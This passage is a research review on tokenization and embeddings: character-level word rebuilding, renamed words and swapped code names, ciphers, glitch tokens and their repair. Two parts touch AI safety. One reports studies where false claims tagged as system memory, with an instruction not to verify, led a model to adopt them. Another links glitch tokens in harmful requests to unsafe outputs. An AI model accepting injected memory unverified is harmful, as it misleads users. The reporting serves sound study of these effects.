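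| Model | Canonical accuracy | Character-level accuracy | Highest share of tokens recovered in any layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B-It | 96.8% | 93.3% | 96.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 95.6% | 93.3% | 53.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 88.6% | 52.8% | 69.9% |

The recovery score predicts performance poorly across model families. Llama recovered more tokens than Qwen but lost far more accuracy. Within the Qwen and Gemma families, larger models had stronger recovery in the early layers and lost less accuracy, but size could affect recovery and accuracy independently.

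Yang and colleagues then edited the internal vectors at a word's characters, removing the part that points along the word's output row, much as the edit to "nurse" removed a gender direction. Accuracy fell sharply when they started removing it in the early layers, but hardly at all when they started in the late layers. They infer that the models need the rebuilt words early on and have already used them by the later layers.

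This evidence is causal but not very specific. An intervention that begins early also changes more layers, and Yang and colleagues describe no control that removes a random direction of the same size. They also measured recovery with input embedding rows but removed output embedding rows. The two may differ greatly in Qwen2.5-7B, where they are untied, so the intervention may have removed something other than what the score measured.

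In a more direct test, Yang and colleagues blocked attention between characters of the same word but left attention between words intact. Blocking it in the first five layers lowered the recovery scores of all three models. Accuracy also dropped when the blocking began in the early layers, but it dropped much less when the blocking began in later layers.

They give one example that measures an association directly. Given "What is the capital of France?" as single characters, the model assigned "Paris" a probability of 0.9998. When they blocked attention only among the six letters of "France", that probability fell to 0.18, with "Rome" at 0.17, "Berlin" at 0.12 and "Madrid" at 0.07. The model still favoured the names of cities, so it was apparently still using the rest of the question but could no longer identify the country. This is only one prompt, but the result fits the idea that the link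 from France to Paris depends on first rebuilding "France" from its letters.

### How a vector can carry spelling

Rebuilding a word from letters would be much harder if the model had learned nothing about spelling. But the network never receives token strings, so it has to learn spelling from how the tokens occur together. Zheng and colleagues give the example of "dictionary", which is a single token in GPT-2, while its plural is split into " diction" and "aries". The two words share no token, although they have nearly the same meaning and letters. A model that knows which letters its tokens contain can relate many such pairs.

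Researchers look for this knowledge with a probe, a small classifier that receives a token's vector and predicts, for example, whether the token contains the letter "g". Zheng and colleagues cite two 2022 studies, by Itzhak and Levy and by Kaushal and Mahowald, which found that embeddings reliably contain information about characters, especially in larger models. A successful probe shows only a correlation, since the language model may never use the information the probe extracts.

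The letter game is a newer test of what models can do with that information. In Steger and colleagues' experiments, the frozen 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 83.9% with ten examples in the prompt and canonical tokens throughout. Ten examples can't teach the spelling of other words, so much of the model's spelling knowledge must already have been in its weights. The test doesn't show whether that knowledge was in the embedding rows or the layers.

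Training on varied tokenizations appears to be one way for a model to acquire it. Steger and colleagues trained a model with only 50 million parameters from scratch twice, once on canonical tokens and once with some tokens randomly split. After the same fine-tuning on the letter game, the version first trained with split tokens was substantially more accurate.

So if someone relabels " her" as " zorp", any spelling information in the row still describes "her". If the model is then prompted for the letters of " zorp", it would presumably output h, e and r.

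### Shared pieces and the choice of tokenizer

The pieces a word is split into also have their own associations. Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2026) point out in *TokSuite* that a model can reuse what it has learned about "dog" if its tokenizer splits "dogs" into "dog" and "s". If the tokenizer has a separate entry for "dogs", the plural gets its own embedding row, and the model has to learn how it relates to "dog".

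Sharing tokens is less helpful when words share a spelling by coincidence. If a tokenizer split "carpet" into "car" and "pet", the network would receive vectors associated with vehicles and animals, and the early layers would have to replace those associations with ones about floors. The erasure that Feucht and colleagues observed suggests that this often works. But for more than a fifth of multi-token words, Kaplan and colleagues could not recover the word from any layer, and the pieces' associations may have more influence in those cases. A direct test would compare the probability of " engine" after "carpet" as one token and after "car" and "pet", with an unrelated word as a control.

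The choice of tokenizer before training can matter more than the robustness of finished models suggests. Altıntaş and colleagues trained 14 models with the same architecture, training settings and sources of text, each with about a billion parameters, not counting embeddings. The models used different tokenizers, with vocabularies ranging from 259 to more than 256,000 entries. Tokens with the same string started from the same vector in every model. Differences in ability between the trained models therefore came largely from the tokenizer.

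They tested the models on simple questions in five languages, then altered the questions in ways that occur in practice, such as replacing a Latin "a" with the identical-looking Cyrillic letter or typing Turkish without its special characters. The model that read single bytes and the one with TokenMonster, a tokenizer that looks ahead before choosing a token, were substantially more robust than those with standard tokenizers. Spelling noise harmed performance more in the other languages than in English, and every model had trouble with unusual Unicode styles and technical notation.

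These results limit how far Zheng and colleagues' findings apply, but they don't contradict them. Altıntaş and colleagues changed the text itself, so their models received different characters as well as different tokens. The models also trained on the same number of tokens, about 100 billion, which was roughly 100 gigabytes of text for the byte-level model and 471 gigabytes for the one with Gemma 2's tokenizer. The byte-level model was among the most robust even though it trained on less than a quarter as much text as the one with Gemma 2's tokenizer.

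## Renaming things in the text a model reads

If a prompt defines "letter" as a word for a mouse, the network still looks up the usual embedding for " letter", which training has tied to stamps and envelopes. Only the network's layers can override that meaning, by using attention to bring in information from the definition. An invented word such as "zorp" has fewer trained associations to compete with the new meaning, although the tokens it is split into may have some.

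Goworek and Dubossarsky (2026), in *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following*, measured this competition in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. They combined 30 words into 870 ordered pairs and instructed the model to interpret one word of each pair as if it were the other. The model then continued a sentence such as "The cat chased the tiny gray", where "mouse" is the natural next word. Averaged over all pairs, the natural word had a probability of 18% without the instruction, and the other word about 0%. When the instruction gave the other word the natural word's meaning, the other word's probability rose to 59% and the natural word's fell to 2%.

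Part of the rise to 59% probably comes from repetition, since a word that has just appeared in a prompt often becomes more likely. But the instruction contained both words, so repetition can't explain why the natural word became less likely.

A single later sentence could undo the instruction. After an instruction redefined "letter" as "mouse", an ordinary sentence like "The mouse eats crumbs" made "mouse" the more likely completion again. "The letter eats crumbs", which fits the instruction, changed almost nothing. When the instruction instead redefined "mouse" as "letter", "The letter eats crumbs" reversed the model's preference. Without an instruction, such sentences had little effect.

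Going back to "mouse" isn't strictly a mistake, because an instruction to read "letter" as "mouse" doesn't forbid the word "mouse". The test also measures only which name the model outputs for a mouse, not which words become likely after "letter".

### Exchanged names in code

Code allows a stricter test because the rules of the language determine the right answer. In Python, `len` normally returns the length of something and `print` displays it, but a programmer can exchange the two names. Miceli-Barone, Barez and colleagues (2023), in *The Larger They Are, the Harder They Fail*, give this example:

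```
len, print = print, len
def print_len(x):
    "Print the length of x"
```

After the first line, the correct way to finish the function is `len(print(x))`, because `print` now computes the length and `len` displays it. In an ordinary program, it would be `print(len(x))`.

Miceli-Barone and colleagues made 1,000 such cases from functions on GitHub and compared the probabilities that models gave to the correct code and to the usual code, which was wrong here. Every model they tested this way, from OpenAI, Meta, Salesforce and Google, had an accuracy of zero. In Meta's OPT family and OpenAI's text-based GPT-3 family, larger models preferred the wrong code more strongly, a pattern known as inverse scaling. Results for Salesforce's CodeGen models, which specialise in code, changed little with size. In a separate test, early chat models were asked to choose between the two programs. Anthropic's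 Claude models were right 10% to 18% of the time and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 less than 4%, while random guessing would score 50%.

The exchange may have affected the models' predictions even though their accuracy was zero. The first line may have made the correct code much more likely than before, but still less likely than the incorrect code.

Nobody seems to have published a rerun of this test on models from 2025 or 2026. The closest newer test is by Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*. They gave models short programs in a simplified version of C, together with formal rules for the language, and asked for the final values of the variables. In one version, familiar operators exchanged meanings, so that + meant subtraction. In another, symbols from the rarely used Caucasian-Albanian script replaced the operators and keywords. These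 are the accuracies on programs that people had written, with one of the two rule notations they tried:

| Model | Usual meanings | Exchanged meanings | New symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3 70B, reasoning step by step | 77% | 2% | 48% |
| DeepSeek-Qwen 32B | 95% | 3% | 77% |
| QwQ 32B | 98% | 7% | 86% |
| o3-mini | 100% | 63% | 95% |
| GPT-5-mini | 100% | 79% | 99% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99% | 98% | 100% |

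Most of these models could learn a new symbol from the rules far more easily than a new meaning for an old symbol. Gemini 2.5 Pro could do both, so the failure that Miceli-Barone and colleagues found in 2023 isn't a general limit of language models. Writing the rules in the other notation raised QwQ's accuracy on exchanged operators from 7% to 71% but lowered o3-mini's from 63% to 41%.

A follow-up by Marinov, Thimmaiah and colleagues (2026), *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics*, seems at first to contradict this. It asked open models only whether a program would run and, if not, which rule it broke. On human-written programs, exchanging operators lowered accuracy by a median of 19 percentage points, and using new symbols lowered it by 32.

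The task probably explains the difference. The programs contained one of five errors or none, in equal numbers, and the exchange altered the key symbol in only one error, division by zero, which now appeared with a multiplication sign. A model that ignored the exchange would miss those cases, a sixth of the total, but could still get nearly everything else right. It would lose about 17 points, close to the median loss. New symbols also replaced the keywords involved in two of the other errors. Even on this task, two of the three best models had more trouble with exchanged operators than with new symbols. DeepSeek-Qwen 32B, for example, scored 99% with the usual symbols, 98% with new ones and 77% with exchanged ones, using the notation that suited it better.

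Renaming a variable throughout a program doesn't change the program's output, but it can affect how well a model predicts that output. *When Names Disappear* (2025) reports that hiding meaningful names made models' predictions worse, often by more than ten points. This may be because familiar names help models recall code and results they have memorised. In a separate experiment, hiding the names often removed the effect of memorisation entirely. *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation* (2026), a case study of Claude Opus 4.6, found that the model kept wrong but plausible names when it reconstructed code that someone had deliberately made hard to read.

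### Substitution ciphers

In the code tests, models are told the new meanings. *ICL CIPHERS* (Fang, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) instead had models infer them from solved examples in the prompt, which is called in-context learning (ICL). It replaced part of the vocabulary with randomly chosen tokens of similar frequency. In the reversible version, a token always gets the same substitute, so "school" might become "apple" in every example and in the test question. In the irreversible version, each occurrence gets a new random substitute.

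The reversible cipher gives tokens new IDs but leaves the embedding rows where they are, so permutation equivariance doesn't apply and the model has to work out the substitution. The reversible and non-reversible ciphers replace the same tokens, so a model can guess equally well from the intact words in either case. The gap in accuracy between them measures how much the model gains from consistent substitution.

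This table gives the accuracy with 20 examples in the prompt, first for the irreversible and then for the reversible cipher:

| Task and share of vocabulary replaced | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | OLMo 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (sentiment), 50% | 58.3 / 63.1 | 69.0 / 73.5 | 67.7 / 72.7 | 70.5 / 74.2 |
| Amazon reviews (sentiment), 60% | 64.7 / 72.3 | 72.6 / 77.9 | 77.2 / 80.2 | 80.8 / 85.0 |
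| HellaSwag (sentence endings), 30% | 29.7 / 31.9 | 52.8 / 62.3 | 25.9 / 26.1 | 37.1 / 36.6 |
| WinoGrande (pronouns), 10% | 53.7 / 55.5 | 61.3 / 62.5 | 53.4 / 53.1 | 63.5 / 63.5 |

The reversible cipher gave better results in 13 of the 16 combinations, usually by a few points. The gap was about the same in Llama 3.1 70B and the instruction-tuned 8B model, although both scored higher overall.

But a model can benefit from a consistent cipher without deciphering it. If "today" replaces "love" in every review, the examples pair "today" with positive labels. The model can learn this new association from the examples and use it to classify the next review, without connecting "today" to "love" or to anything it had already learned about love.

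The results fit this explanation fairly well. The gap was most consistent in the two sentiment tasks, where linking a word to a label is enough. It was small or absent on WinoGrande, though Fang and colleagues replaced only a tenth of the vocabulary there. Qwen's gain of 9.5 points on HellaSwag is harder to explain unless the model did some real deciphering. Fang and colleagues also looked for the original words in the models' internal vectors and found trends they call "promising, albeit weak". Models that learn from constantly reshuffled vocabularies are a different case from these ordinary models.

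### Renaming people and places

A name like "Geoffrey Hinton" gives a model access to facts that the surrounding text may not contain. If someone replaces the name, the model may lose access to those facts but still be able to read the text.

To separate the two abilities, *SynthWorlds* (Gu, Bhat et al., 2025) builds two sets of more than 6,000 documents from the same facts. One set uses real names and the other invented ones, so Geoffrey Hinton becomes Caleb Ardent and Toronto becomes Metrovale. The renaming is consistent, so the University of Toronto becomes the University of Metrovale. The sentences have the same structure in both sets. One question asks who the city where Ryan Reynolds was born is named after, and the answer is George Vancouver. In the invented version, the question is about Derek Veylan, who was born in Metronis, and the answer is Altheon Metronis.

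With P_real and P_invented for a model's scores in the two worlds, the knowledge advantage is

KA = P_real − P_invented

Without the documents, a model has no information about where Derek Veylan was born, so its score on the invented questions should be near zero. The gap between its scores in the two worlds then measures stored knowledge. When the models could search the documents, they scored higher in both worlds, and the gap sometimes narrowed but didn't close.

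The remaining gap may reflect the model's use of memory rather than a loss of reading ability. A model that fails to find the right document can still answer the question about Ryan Reynolds from memory, but not the one about Derek Veylan. A better test of reading would put all the necessary text in the prompt and change only the names.

*Honeyed Words, Hidden Daggers* (2026) comes close to this by renaming the characters in 508 multiple-choice questions about scenes that involve mock politeness. It kept the dialogue, plot, ranks and relationships the same, and averaged the results over two different sets of names. Accuracy fell by between 3.5 and 9.7 points for DeepSeek V4 Pro, Qwen3.8-Max, Qwen3.8-27B and a smaller base model, with the largest drop for Qwen3.8-Max. A fifth model, CPR, kept its overall accuracy.

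Part of these four models' original scores must therefore have depended on the names, perhaps because the models remembered the scenes or had associations with the characters. The test ran with extended reasoning switched off, and the models might rely less on names if they could reason through the dialogue before answering.

A model may recall a fact under one name for a thing but not under another, even when both names are real. *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026) tested 13 models on factual questions in which only the name of the subject changed. Answers were most consistent across small spelling differences, such as capitals or accents, and less consistent across common errors. Alternative names and abbreviations reduced consistency more, although long versions of a name had less effect, possibly because they share words with the usual one. Larger models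 were often more consistent, but none was perfectly consistent.

### The same claim under another role

Chat models read conversations in which markers identify each part as coming from the system, the user, a tool or the model itself. A developer can change a marker without changing the text it labels. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (Chen, Su and colleagues, 2026) did this with false claims.

They took a model's solution to a problem and inserted a false step into its reasoning, such as "5 × 16 = 96". They kept only the tasks in which the model carried on without correcting the error. Then they asked it to check its reasoning, either with nothing added or with an exact copy of the claim in a user message, a tool result or a system message tagged as memory. Qwen2.5-72B, itself one of the tested models, judged whether each response explicitly rejected the claim. The table gives the share of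 responses that did:

| Model and task | No copy | User message | Tool result | System memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B, arithmetic | 17% | 43% | 43% | 70% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, arithmetic | 0% | 60% | 3% | 87% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, ordering puzzles | 0% | 93% | 27% | 77% |
| GPT-4o, arithmetic | 40% | 90% | 87% | 83% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, arithmetic | 53% | 93% | 90% | 93% |
| gpt-oss-20B, arithmetic | 77% | 93% | 80% | 93% |

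Repeating the claim also draws attention to it, so Chen and colleagues ran controls on Qwen's arithmetic tasks. A second copy inside the model's own reasoning raised the rate by only 7 points. Copies set apart by plain brackets, the word "NOTE" or a neutral tag brought it to between 33% and 40%, compared with 70% for system memory. Setting the claim apart therefore explains some of the increase, and the role and its tag explain the rest. A nonsense tag in the same system role worked less well, so the word "memory" itself contributed.

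The false claim has the same tokens in every case, so it selects the same embedding rows. The difference in behaviour must come from the surrounding text, and the controls suggest that the role markers and the tag are responsible. Chen and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning rewards models for responding to text from users, systems and tools, but gives them little practice in rejecting their own reasoning. If so, the role markers have acquired associations with behaviour, just as "dog" has with barking. The best role varied with the task, so a marker doesn't have one fixed effect.

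These results measure whether a model points out the false step. Models often worked out the correct answer without mentioning it, and scoring only the final answers showed no significant change. Each figure comes from at most 30 tasks, which Chen and colleagues chose because the models had at first failed to point out the error. Some reasoning models had little room to improve. DeepSeek-R1 rejected the claim every time, even without a copy, but Qwen3-30B gained 30 points from the memory tag.

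### Length, instructions and what moves to a new name

A longer prompt can strengthen a word's new meaning, but it can also make the old meaning more likely to return. With Llama 3.1 8B on the Amazon reviews, the reversible cipher's advantage grew from 4.7 points with 5 examples to 10.1 with 50. On HellaSwag, it shrank from 2.5 points to 0.8. More examples evidently help only if the model can use the pattern in them.

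Exchanging operators lowered accuracy much more on longer programs, even for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Its accuracy fell by 1 percentage point on human-written programs, which had a median of 19 lines, and by 7 points on programs of around 100 lines. On automatically generated programs of around 800 lines, it fell by 30 points, from 69% to 39%. Using new symbols instead lowered accuracy on those 800-line programs by 22 points. The longer programs were also more complex, and a single mistake is enough to make the final values wrong, so these results don't prove that the model gradually reverts to the old meanings.

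Instructions can also outweigh learned habits. When Chen and colleagues placed a false claim in system memory for tasks that Qwen2.5-72B had previously solved, the model's final answer adopted the claim only 3.3% of the time. Adding an instruction to treat the memory as true and not to verify it raised this to 70%. But later text can change an instruction's effect. In the test with "mouse" and "letter", one ordinary sentence overrode the explicit instruction that came before it.

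The associations a model can apply to a new name depend on the information in the prompt about the thing named. If the prompt makes clear what kind of thing it is, the model can apply general knowledge about that kind, such as what it has learned about universities to the University of Metrovale. Describing a zorp as a dog should therefore make " barks" more likely after "The zorp", although none of these studies measured that directly. Facts about one individual are harder to transfer. If a story renames Laika, the first dog in orbit, and omits every clue to who she was, the model cannot connect the new name to her flight. The weights still link "Laika" to space, so using the old name would restore the association.

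## Vocabulary entries that training hardly touched

A tokenizer splits an invented name such as "zorp" into tokens that appeared many times in the model's training data. Some other strings have their own vocabulary entry, but one that hardly ever appeared in that data. Such an entry has a string, an ID and a vector but few learned associations, and the model may be unable even to repeat the string.

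### From " SolidGoldMagikarp" to a detection method

Rumbelow and Watkins drew attention to the problem in 2023 by reporting a set of odd tokens in GPT-2 and GPT-3. The best known is " SolidGoldMagikarp", which looks like a username. According to Miyashita's *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026), the models could not repeat these tokens correctly, and the tokens' vectors lay near the centre of the embedding space.

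Some vocabulary entries are barely trained because developers build the tokenizer before they train the model, often from different text. A string that is frequent in the tokenizer's text can become a token even if it is rare in the model's training text, perhaps because the developers filtered out its source. Training then provides few examples for learning that token's vectors.

Each training step adjusts every output row, so even the rows of tokens that never occur move away from their random starting values. Training pushes all of these rows down in much the same way, so they tend to end up close together. *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that glitch tokens cluster in the embedding space, and this shared push probably helps explain why. *GlitchMiner* (2024) lists unusually short vectors as another common trait. But a search based on clusters found only 63.2% of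 the glitch tokens on average, so many of them have no obvious geometric mark.

Land and Bartolo turned the discovery into a routine procedure in *Fishing for Magikarp* (2024). They listed entries with suspicious vectors, then prompted the model to repeat each one. According to their results, reposted as *How Many Glitch Tokens Hide in Popular LLMs?*, the suspicious vectors matched both the repetition test and the frequency of the tokens in OLMo's training data. The match with token frequency ties the suspicious vectors to a lack of training, not just to odd behaviour.

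*MUTANT* (Rana, Menezes and colleagues, 2025) used a related method on models with about a billion parameters. The researchers added dummy tokens that never occurred in the training text, averaged their vectors after training, and looked for real tokens close to that average. They found far fewer such tokens when the last tenth of the vocabulary consisted largely of phrases such as "in the morning" instead of increasingly rare pieces of words. Because the method measures only closeness to the dummy tokens, it identifies tokens that may fail but doesn't prove that they do.

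Miyashita's method needs only the output table. It rotates the table so that the axes follow the table's main directions, then scores each token by adding up the absolute values of its coordinates. A short row gets a low score whatever its direction. With a cutoff of two standard deviations below the mean, the method flagged 4.9% of entries in GPT-OSS-120B, 3.9% in Qwen2.5-1.5B and 2.2% in Gemma-2-2B.

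In GPT-OSS, the low-scoring tokens included reserved entries with no text, a well-known Chinese glitch token, and a group of Chinese strings from lottery and gambling spam. Perhaps the tokenizer's training text contained spam that OpenAI removed before training the model. In Gemma, the lowest-scoring tokens were mostly single characters and control characters, which Miyashita considers redundant entries more than glitch tokens. Miyashita did not test how the models behaved with the flagged entries.

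### Leftovers from the merge rules

An entry can also be rare because it served only as a step towards longer tokens. *LiteToken* (Sun, Yang and colleagues, 2026) calls these entries intermediate merge residues. Qwen's tokenizer, for example, has an entry for " includ". The string was frequent when the tokenizer created it, but once " include", " includes" and " including" had their own entries, " includ" hardly ever occurred alone. The entry "safeguar", which Sennrich and colleagues noticed in 2015, is another such residue.

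To find residues, Sun and colleagues calculate

R = F_1 / (F_1 + F_2)

where F_1 counts how often the token remains in the tokenized text and F_2 counts how often it disappears into a longer token. If " includ" remained 10 times and disappeared 990 times, R would be 0.01. A low ratio isn't enough, because "re" and "perform" also occur mostly inside longer tokens but are useful alone. Sun and colleagues therefore also require that the token has little variety among its neighbours on at least one side. By this definition, about 10% of the entries in some widely used tokenizers are residues.

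LiteToken removes these residues by running the original tokenizer, splitting any that appear in its output, and merging the pieces again without them. For example, the original tokenizer splits " corruptions" into " cor" and the residue "ruptions". LiteToken produces " corruption" and "s", so the model gets a familiar word instead of a rare fragment. Sun and colleagues report that models keep their overall performance without further training, which is plausible because the removed entries were so rare.

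### Deleting the rule for a failing entry

A more obvious repair is to delete the merge rule that creates a glitch token, so that the model receives the text in smaller pieces. Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) tried this in *GlitchPatch* on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3.8-27B. They prompted the models to repeat each vocabulary entry, spell it and count its characters, and classed an entry as a glitch token if the model failed any of these tests. They then deleted the last merge rule for every glitch token at once and reran the tests.

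| | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of vocabulary failing before | 17.17% | 11.86% |
| Failing entries repaired | 36.82% | 40.73% |
| Normal entries broken | 9.73% | 6.48% |
| Share of vocabulary failing afterwards | 18.91% | 12.74% |

The models had far more normal entries than failing ones, so the deletions broke more entries than they repaired. In Llama, they broke about 10,300 and repaired about 8,100.

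Qwen's "rastructure", for example, fails by itself, but the tokenizer also uses it to build "Infrastructure", which passes all three tests. Without the rule for "rastructure", the tokenizer leaves "Infrastructure" in three pieces, and the model fails on that word too. The row for "Infrastructure" is still in the table, unchanged, but the tokenizer no longer uses it for the word. Qwen may still associate the three pieces with roads and bridges, since models often cope with unusual tokenizations, but the tests don't measure this because they cover only repetition, spelling and counting.

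Deleting more rules split the entries into smaller pieces but didn't reliably help. When Tang and colleagues also deleted the rules one level further down, the share of failing entries repaired fell to 33.14% in Llama but rose to 44.23% in Qwen. Deleting a third level raised Llama's share and lowered Qwen's. The damage to normal entries grew with every level deleted.

### Replacing only the failing IDs

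In GlitchPatch, the tokenizer runs with its merge rules unchanged, and a separate program then replaces any known glitch tokens in the output with other tokens that spell the same text. The program replaces "rastructure" when it occurs by itself. "Infrastructure" keeps its single ID because the tokenizer has already merged it into one token.

For each glitch token, GlitchPatch looks for ways to spell the string with normal tokens, adding at most eight. A quick estimate ranks the candidates, and the best eight go through 12 prompts about repetition, spelling and counting. With the default settings, a candidate's score is

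U = N_fix / 12 − 2 N_broken / m − 0.02 Δ / 8

Here m is the number of prompts the model passes with the original token, N_fix is the number of failures that the new spelling repairs, N_broken is the number of passes it turns into failures, and Δ is the number of added tokens. Suppose the model passes 4 of the 12 prompts with the original token. A new spelling that repairs 7 failures, breaks 1 pass and adds 2 tokens scores 0.583 − 0.5 − 0.005 = 0.078, just above the minimum of 0.05. Breaking a second pass would put the score below the minimum. Candidates must also pass three separate checks, and the winner must pass four more prompts before GlitchPatch stores it as a rule.

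Across ten models, this repaired an average of 85.10% of the failing entries, ranging from 80.50% to 91.04%. The average share of the vocabulary that failed fell from 14.88% to 2.27%. The design guarantees that no normal entry breaks, because normal entries keep their IDs.

Most of the benefit came from choosing the right pieces for each string. On three of the models, Tang and colleagues also replaced each glitch token with the pieces from its last merge. This repaired 38% to 44% of the entries, while GlitchPatch repaired 85% to 89%. Splitting every glitch token into single characters or bytes repaired at most 54%, even with no limit on length.

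#### Reaching knowledge through other tokens

Tang and colleagues give an example in which the choice of tokens changes what a model can recall. The model described an icon library when given "fort awesome", which consists of normal tokens, but a game about building forts when given "fortawesome", which is a single glitch token. When GlitchPatch replaced that token with others that spell the same text, the model produced the relevant answer.

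The weights evidently contained the link to the icon library, but the string's own token didn't activate it. The wrong answer was about forts, so the token's embedding row may have had some connection with "fort" and lacked only the more specific link to the library.

A larger test by Tang and colleagues gave a similar result. They sampled 2,000 glitch tokens from each of five models and asked the models about things whose names contained those tokens. Another model, GPT-5.6-Terra, judged 43.7% of the answers relevant before the repair and 69.3% afterwards. Relevance is a looser standard than accuracy, but these answers are better evidence about associations than the spelling and counting tests. Accuracy also rose from 39.5% to 65.7% at copying a sentence containing the token, and from 52.6% to 68.3% at using the token as a name in code.

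The surprise at later words changed less. Tang and colleagues measured it over the 32 tokens that followed a glitch token in passages written for the test, and GlitchPatch lowered it by an average of 3.8% across all ten models. These 32 tokens were the same before and after the repair, so the drop can't come from easier tokens. The average change may have been small because many of the 32 tokens would have been predictable whatever the strange string meant.

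### Editing the row instead

The same lead authors had already introduced GlitchEdit in *One Bad Token Spoils the Barrel* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026). GlitchEdit aims to repair glitch tokens by editing their embedding rows without training. The version used in GlitchPatch's tests mixes a failing row with the rows of 1 to 10 normal neighbours. It tries different proportions and accepts a mixture only if the model's behaviour passes a test.

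The comparison also included two methods that act further inside the network. *GlitchProber* (2024) adjusts internal values while the model runs, and *GlitchCleaner* adds small trained matrices that switch on when a glitch token occurs. The table averages repair rates over ten models, relevant answers over five, and unsafe outputs over three. The last column comes from 1,000 harmful requests per model, each containing a glitch token.

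| Method | What it changes | Failing entries repaired | Relevant answers | Unsafe outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | nothing | none | 43.7% | 23.4% |
| GlitchProber | internal values | 24.63% | 45.2% | 21.2% |
| GlitchEdit | embedding rows | 58.39% | 51.4% | 8.8% |
| GlitchCleaner | added matrices | 70.73% | 58.4% | 15.6% |
| GlitchPatch | input IDs | 85.10% | 69.3% | 6.1% |

GlitchEdit repaired more than half of the failing entries while leaving every layer unchanged, so a large part of the problem must be in the rows. But on all ten models, replacing the token with smaller pieces worked better than improving its row. One likely reason is that a mixture of neighbouring rows contains little about the particular string, while the pieces spell it out and the early layers can combine them. A method that supplies pieces also has an advantage on the tests of spelling and counting. Training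 a row, as in the experiments with new words, might work better than mixing, but the comparison didn't include trained rows.

GlitchEdit also broke 182 of about 1.6 million normal entries across the ten models. Tang and colleagues suggest that tied embeddings may be the cause, because with them the edit also affects the output side.

All these rates depend heavily on the tests. *One Bad Token Spoils the Barrel* reports that GlitchEdit reduced the average rate of unsafe behaviour from 96.36% to 2.87%, whereas in GlitchPatch's tests GlitchEdit reduced it from 23.4% to 8.8%. The starting rates are too far apart for the two studies to have measured the same thing. *GlitchCleaner* reports an average repair rate of 86.88% in its own tests, well above the 70.73% in the table.

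The choice of tokens can affect safety. GlitchPatch reduced unsafe outputs from 23.4% to 6.1% without changing the text of the harmful requests or the model's weights, so the drop must come from the different token IDs.

### What a failed test shows

An entry can fail even if training did not neglect it. Of the 265,098 failures that Tang and colleagues counted across the ten models, only 55% involved the repetition test. On average, a model could repeat and spell about 22% of its failing entries correctly, and these failed only because it miscounted their characters.

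Tang and colleagues reply that at least 80% of each vocabulary passes the counting test, which suggests that the failures depend on the particular tokens. But those tokens may not be under-trained, since a long string is harder to count than a short one, however often it appeared in training. The ranking of the four repair methods doesn't depend on the counting test, though. With repetition as the only criterion, GlitchPatch still repaired 82.2% of the failing entries.

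The number of failed entries also depends on the model's size. Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.1-70B have the same vocabulary, but 22,026 entries failed in the smaller model and 15,878 in the larger one. If both models trained on much the same text, token frequency can't explain the difference. The larger model may have learned more from the same few examples, or it may be better at spelling and counting.

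Some entries are also poorly suited to such tests. Byte-level tokenizers have entries that contain only part of a character. These can be common in training but give the model no readable string to repeat. About 5% of Qwen3.8-27B's failing entries were so short that GlitchPatch found no other way to spell them.

In the questions about names, the models gave relevant answers for 43.7% of the sampled glitch tokens even before any repair, so either many of these tokens had useful associations or the rest of the question made up for their absence. About 29% caused no failure in any of the three practical tasks. A successful repair does not prove that the original row was under-trained, because splitting a word into smaller pieces can make it easier to spell even when the model has learned the word well.

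The best way to identify an under-trained entry is to count how often its token occurs in the model's training text. Researchers can do that for open projects such as OLMo, but for most released models they have to infer which entries are under-trained from the model's vectors and behaviour.

### Entries with too much training

A strange string in the vocabulary can also have a well-trained row. Miyashita looked for such entries by listing the highest-scoring tokens along each of the output table's 30 main directions. In Gemma-2-2B, one of the strongest groups was words in old-fashioned spelling, such as "myſelf", with the long s that printers used before the nineteenth century. Miyashita infers that Gemma's training data contained many digitised old books.

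In Qwen2.5-1.5B, several directions brought up vocabulary that Miyashita considered too inappropriate to print. These groups of words appeared in both the base and instruction-tuned models, so instruction tuning had not removed them. Miyashita attributes them to over-representation, meaning that the words were frequent enough in the training text to strongly affect the embedding table. Glitch tokens, by contrast, result from under-representation in the training text.

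This explanation is plausible but unproven, because Miyashita inferred it from the vectors without counting words in Qwen's training text. The evidence is also weaker than for Gemma's old spellings, whose output rows were very similar to one another. The rows in Qwen's groups were scattered, and the words came from unrelated subjects.

If Miyashita is right, the two kinds of entry need different treatment. Removing a glitch token does little harm, since the model has learned little about it and may do better with other tokens. If an over-represented entry were removed, the model would lose one way of reading and writing the word, but the associations in its layers would remain, and it could still spell the word with smaller tokens.

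## Models trained without stable token vectors

Some researchers have built models in which no token has a learned input vector of its own. In some of these models, every token gets a new random vector for each text, so the layers can't learn to connect barking with a particular vector for "dog". In others, each token has an arbitrary vector that never changes, so the layers can still learn what it stands for.

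### A new vector for every text

Huang, Zelikman and colleagues built models with changing vectors in *Lexinvariant Language Models*. A lexinvariant model gives a text the same probability after any consistent exchange of its tokens. For every permutation π of the vocabulary,

p(x_1, …, x_n) = p(π(x_1), …, π(x_n))

If the tokens are single letters, the same model must give "a big banana" and "e cop cekeke" equal probability, without any change to the model. This is a much stronger property than permutation equivariance, which an ordinary model has only if someone moves its embedding rows along with the token IDs.

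Huang and colleagues train such a model by drawing a random vector for each token at the start of every training sequence. The token keeps this vector until the sequence ends. The same vectors serve as output rows, so the model has to predict the next token's random vector from the vectors before it.

Under this definition, a lexinvariant model must give the same probability of coming next to any two tokens that haven't yet occurred in the text, because exchanging them leaves the context unchanged. If its tokens are whole words, then even after a long article about dogs, the model can't prefer "barks" to "meows" until at least one of them has occurred.

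### Inferring the vocabulary from context

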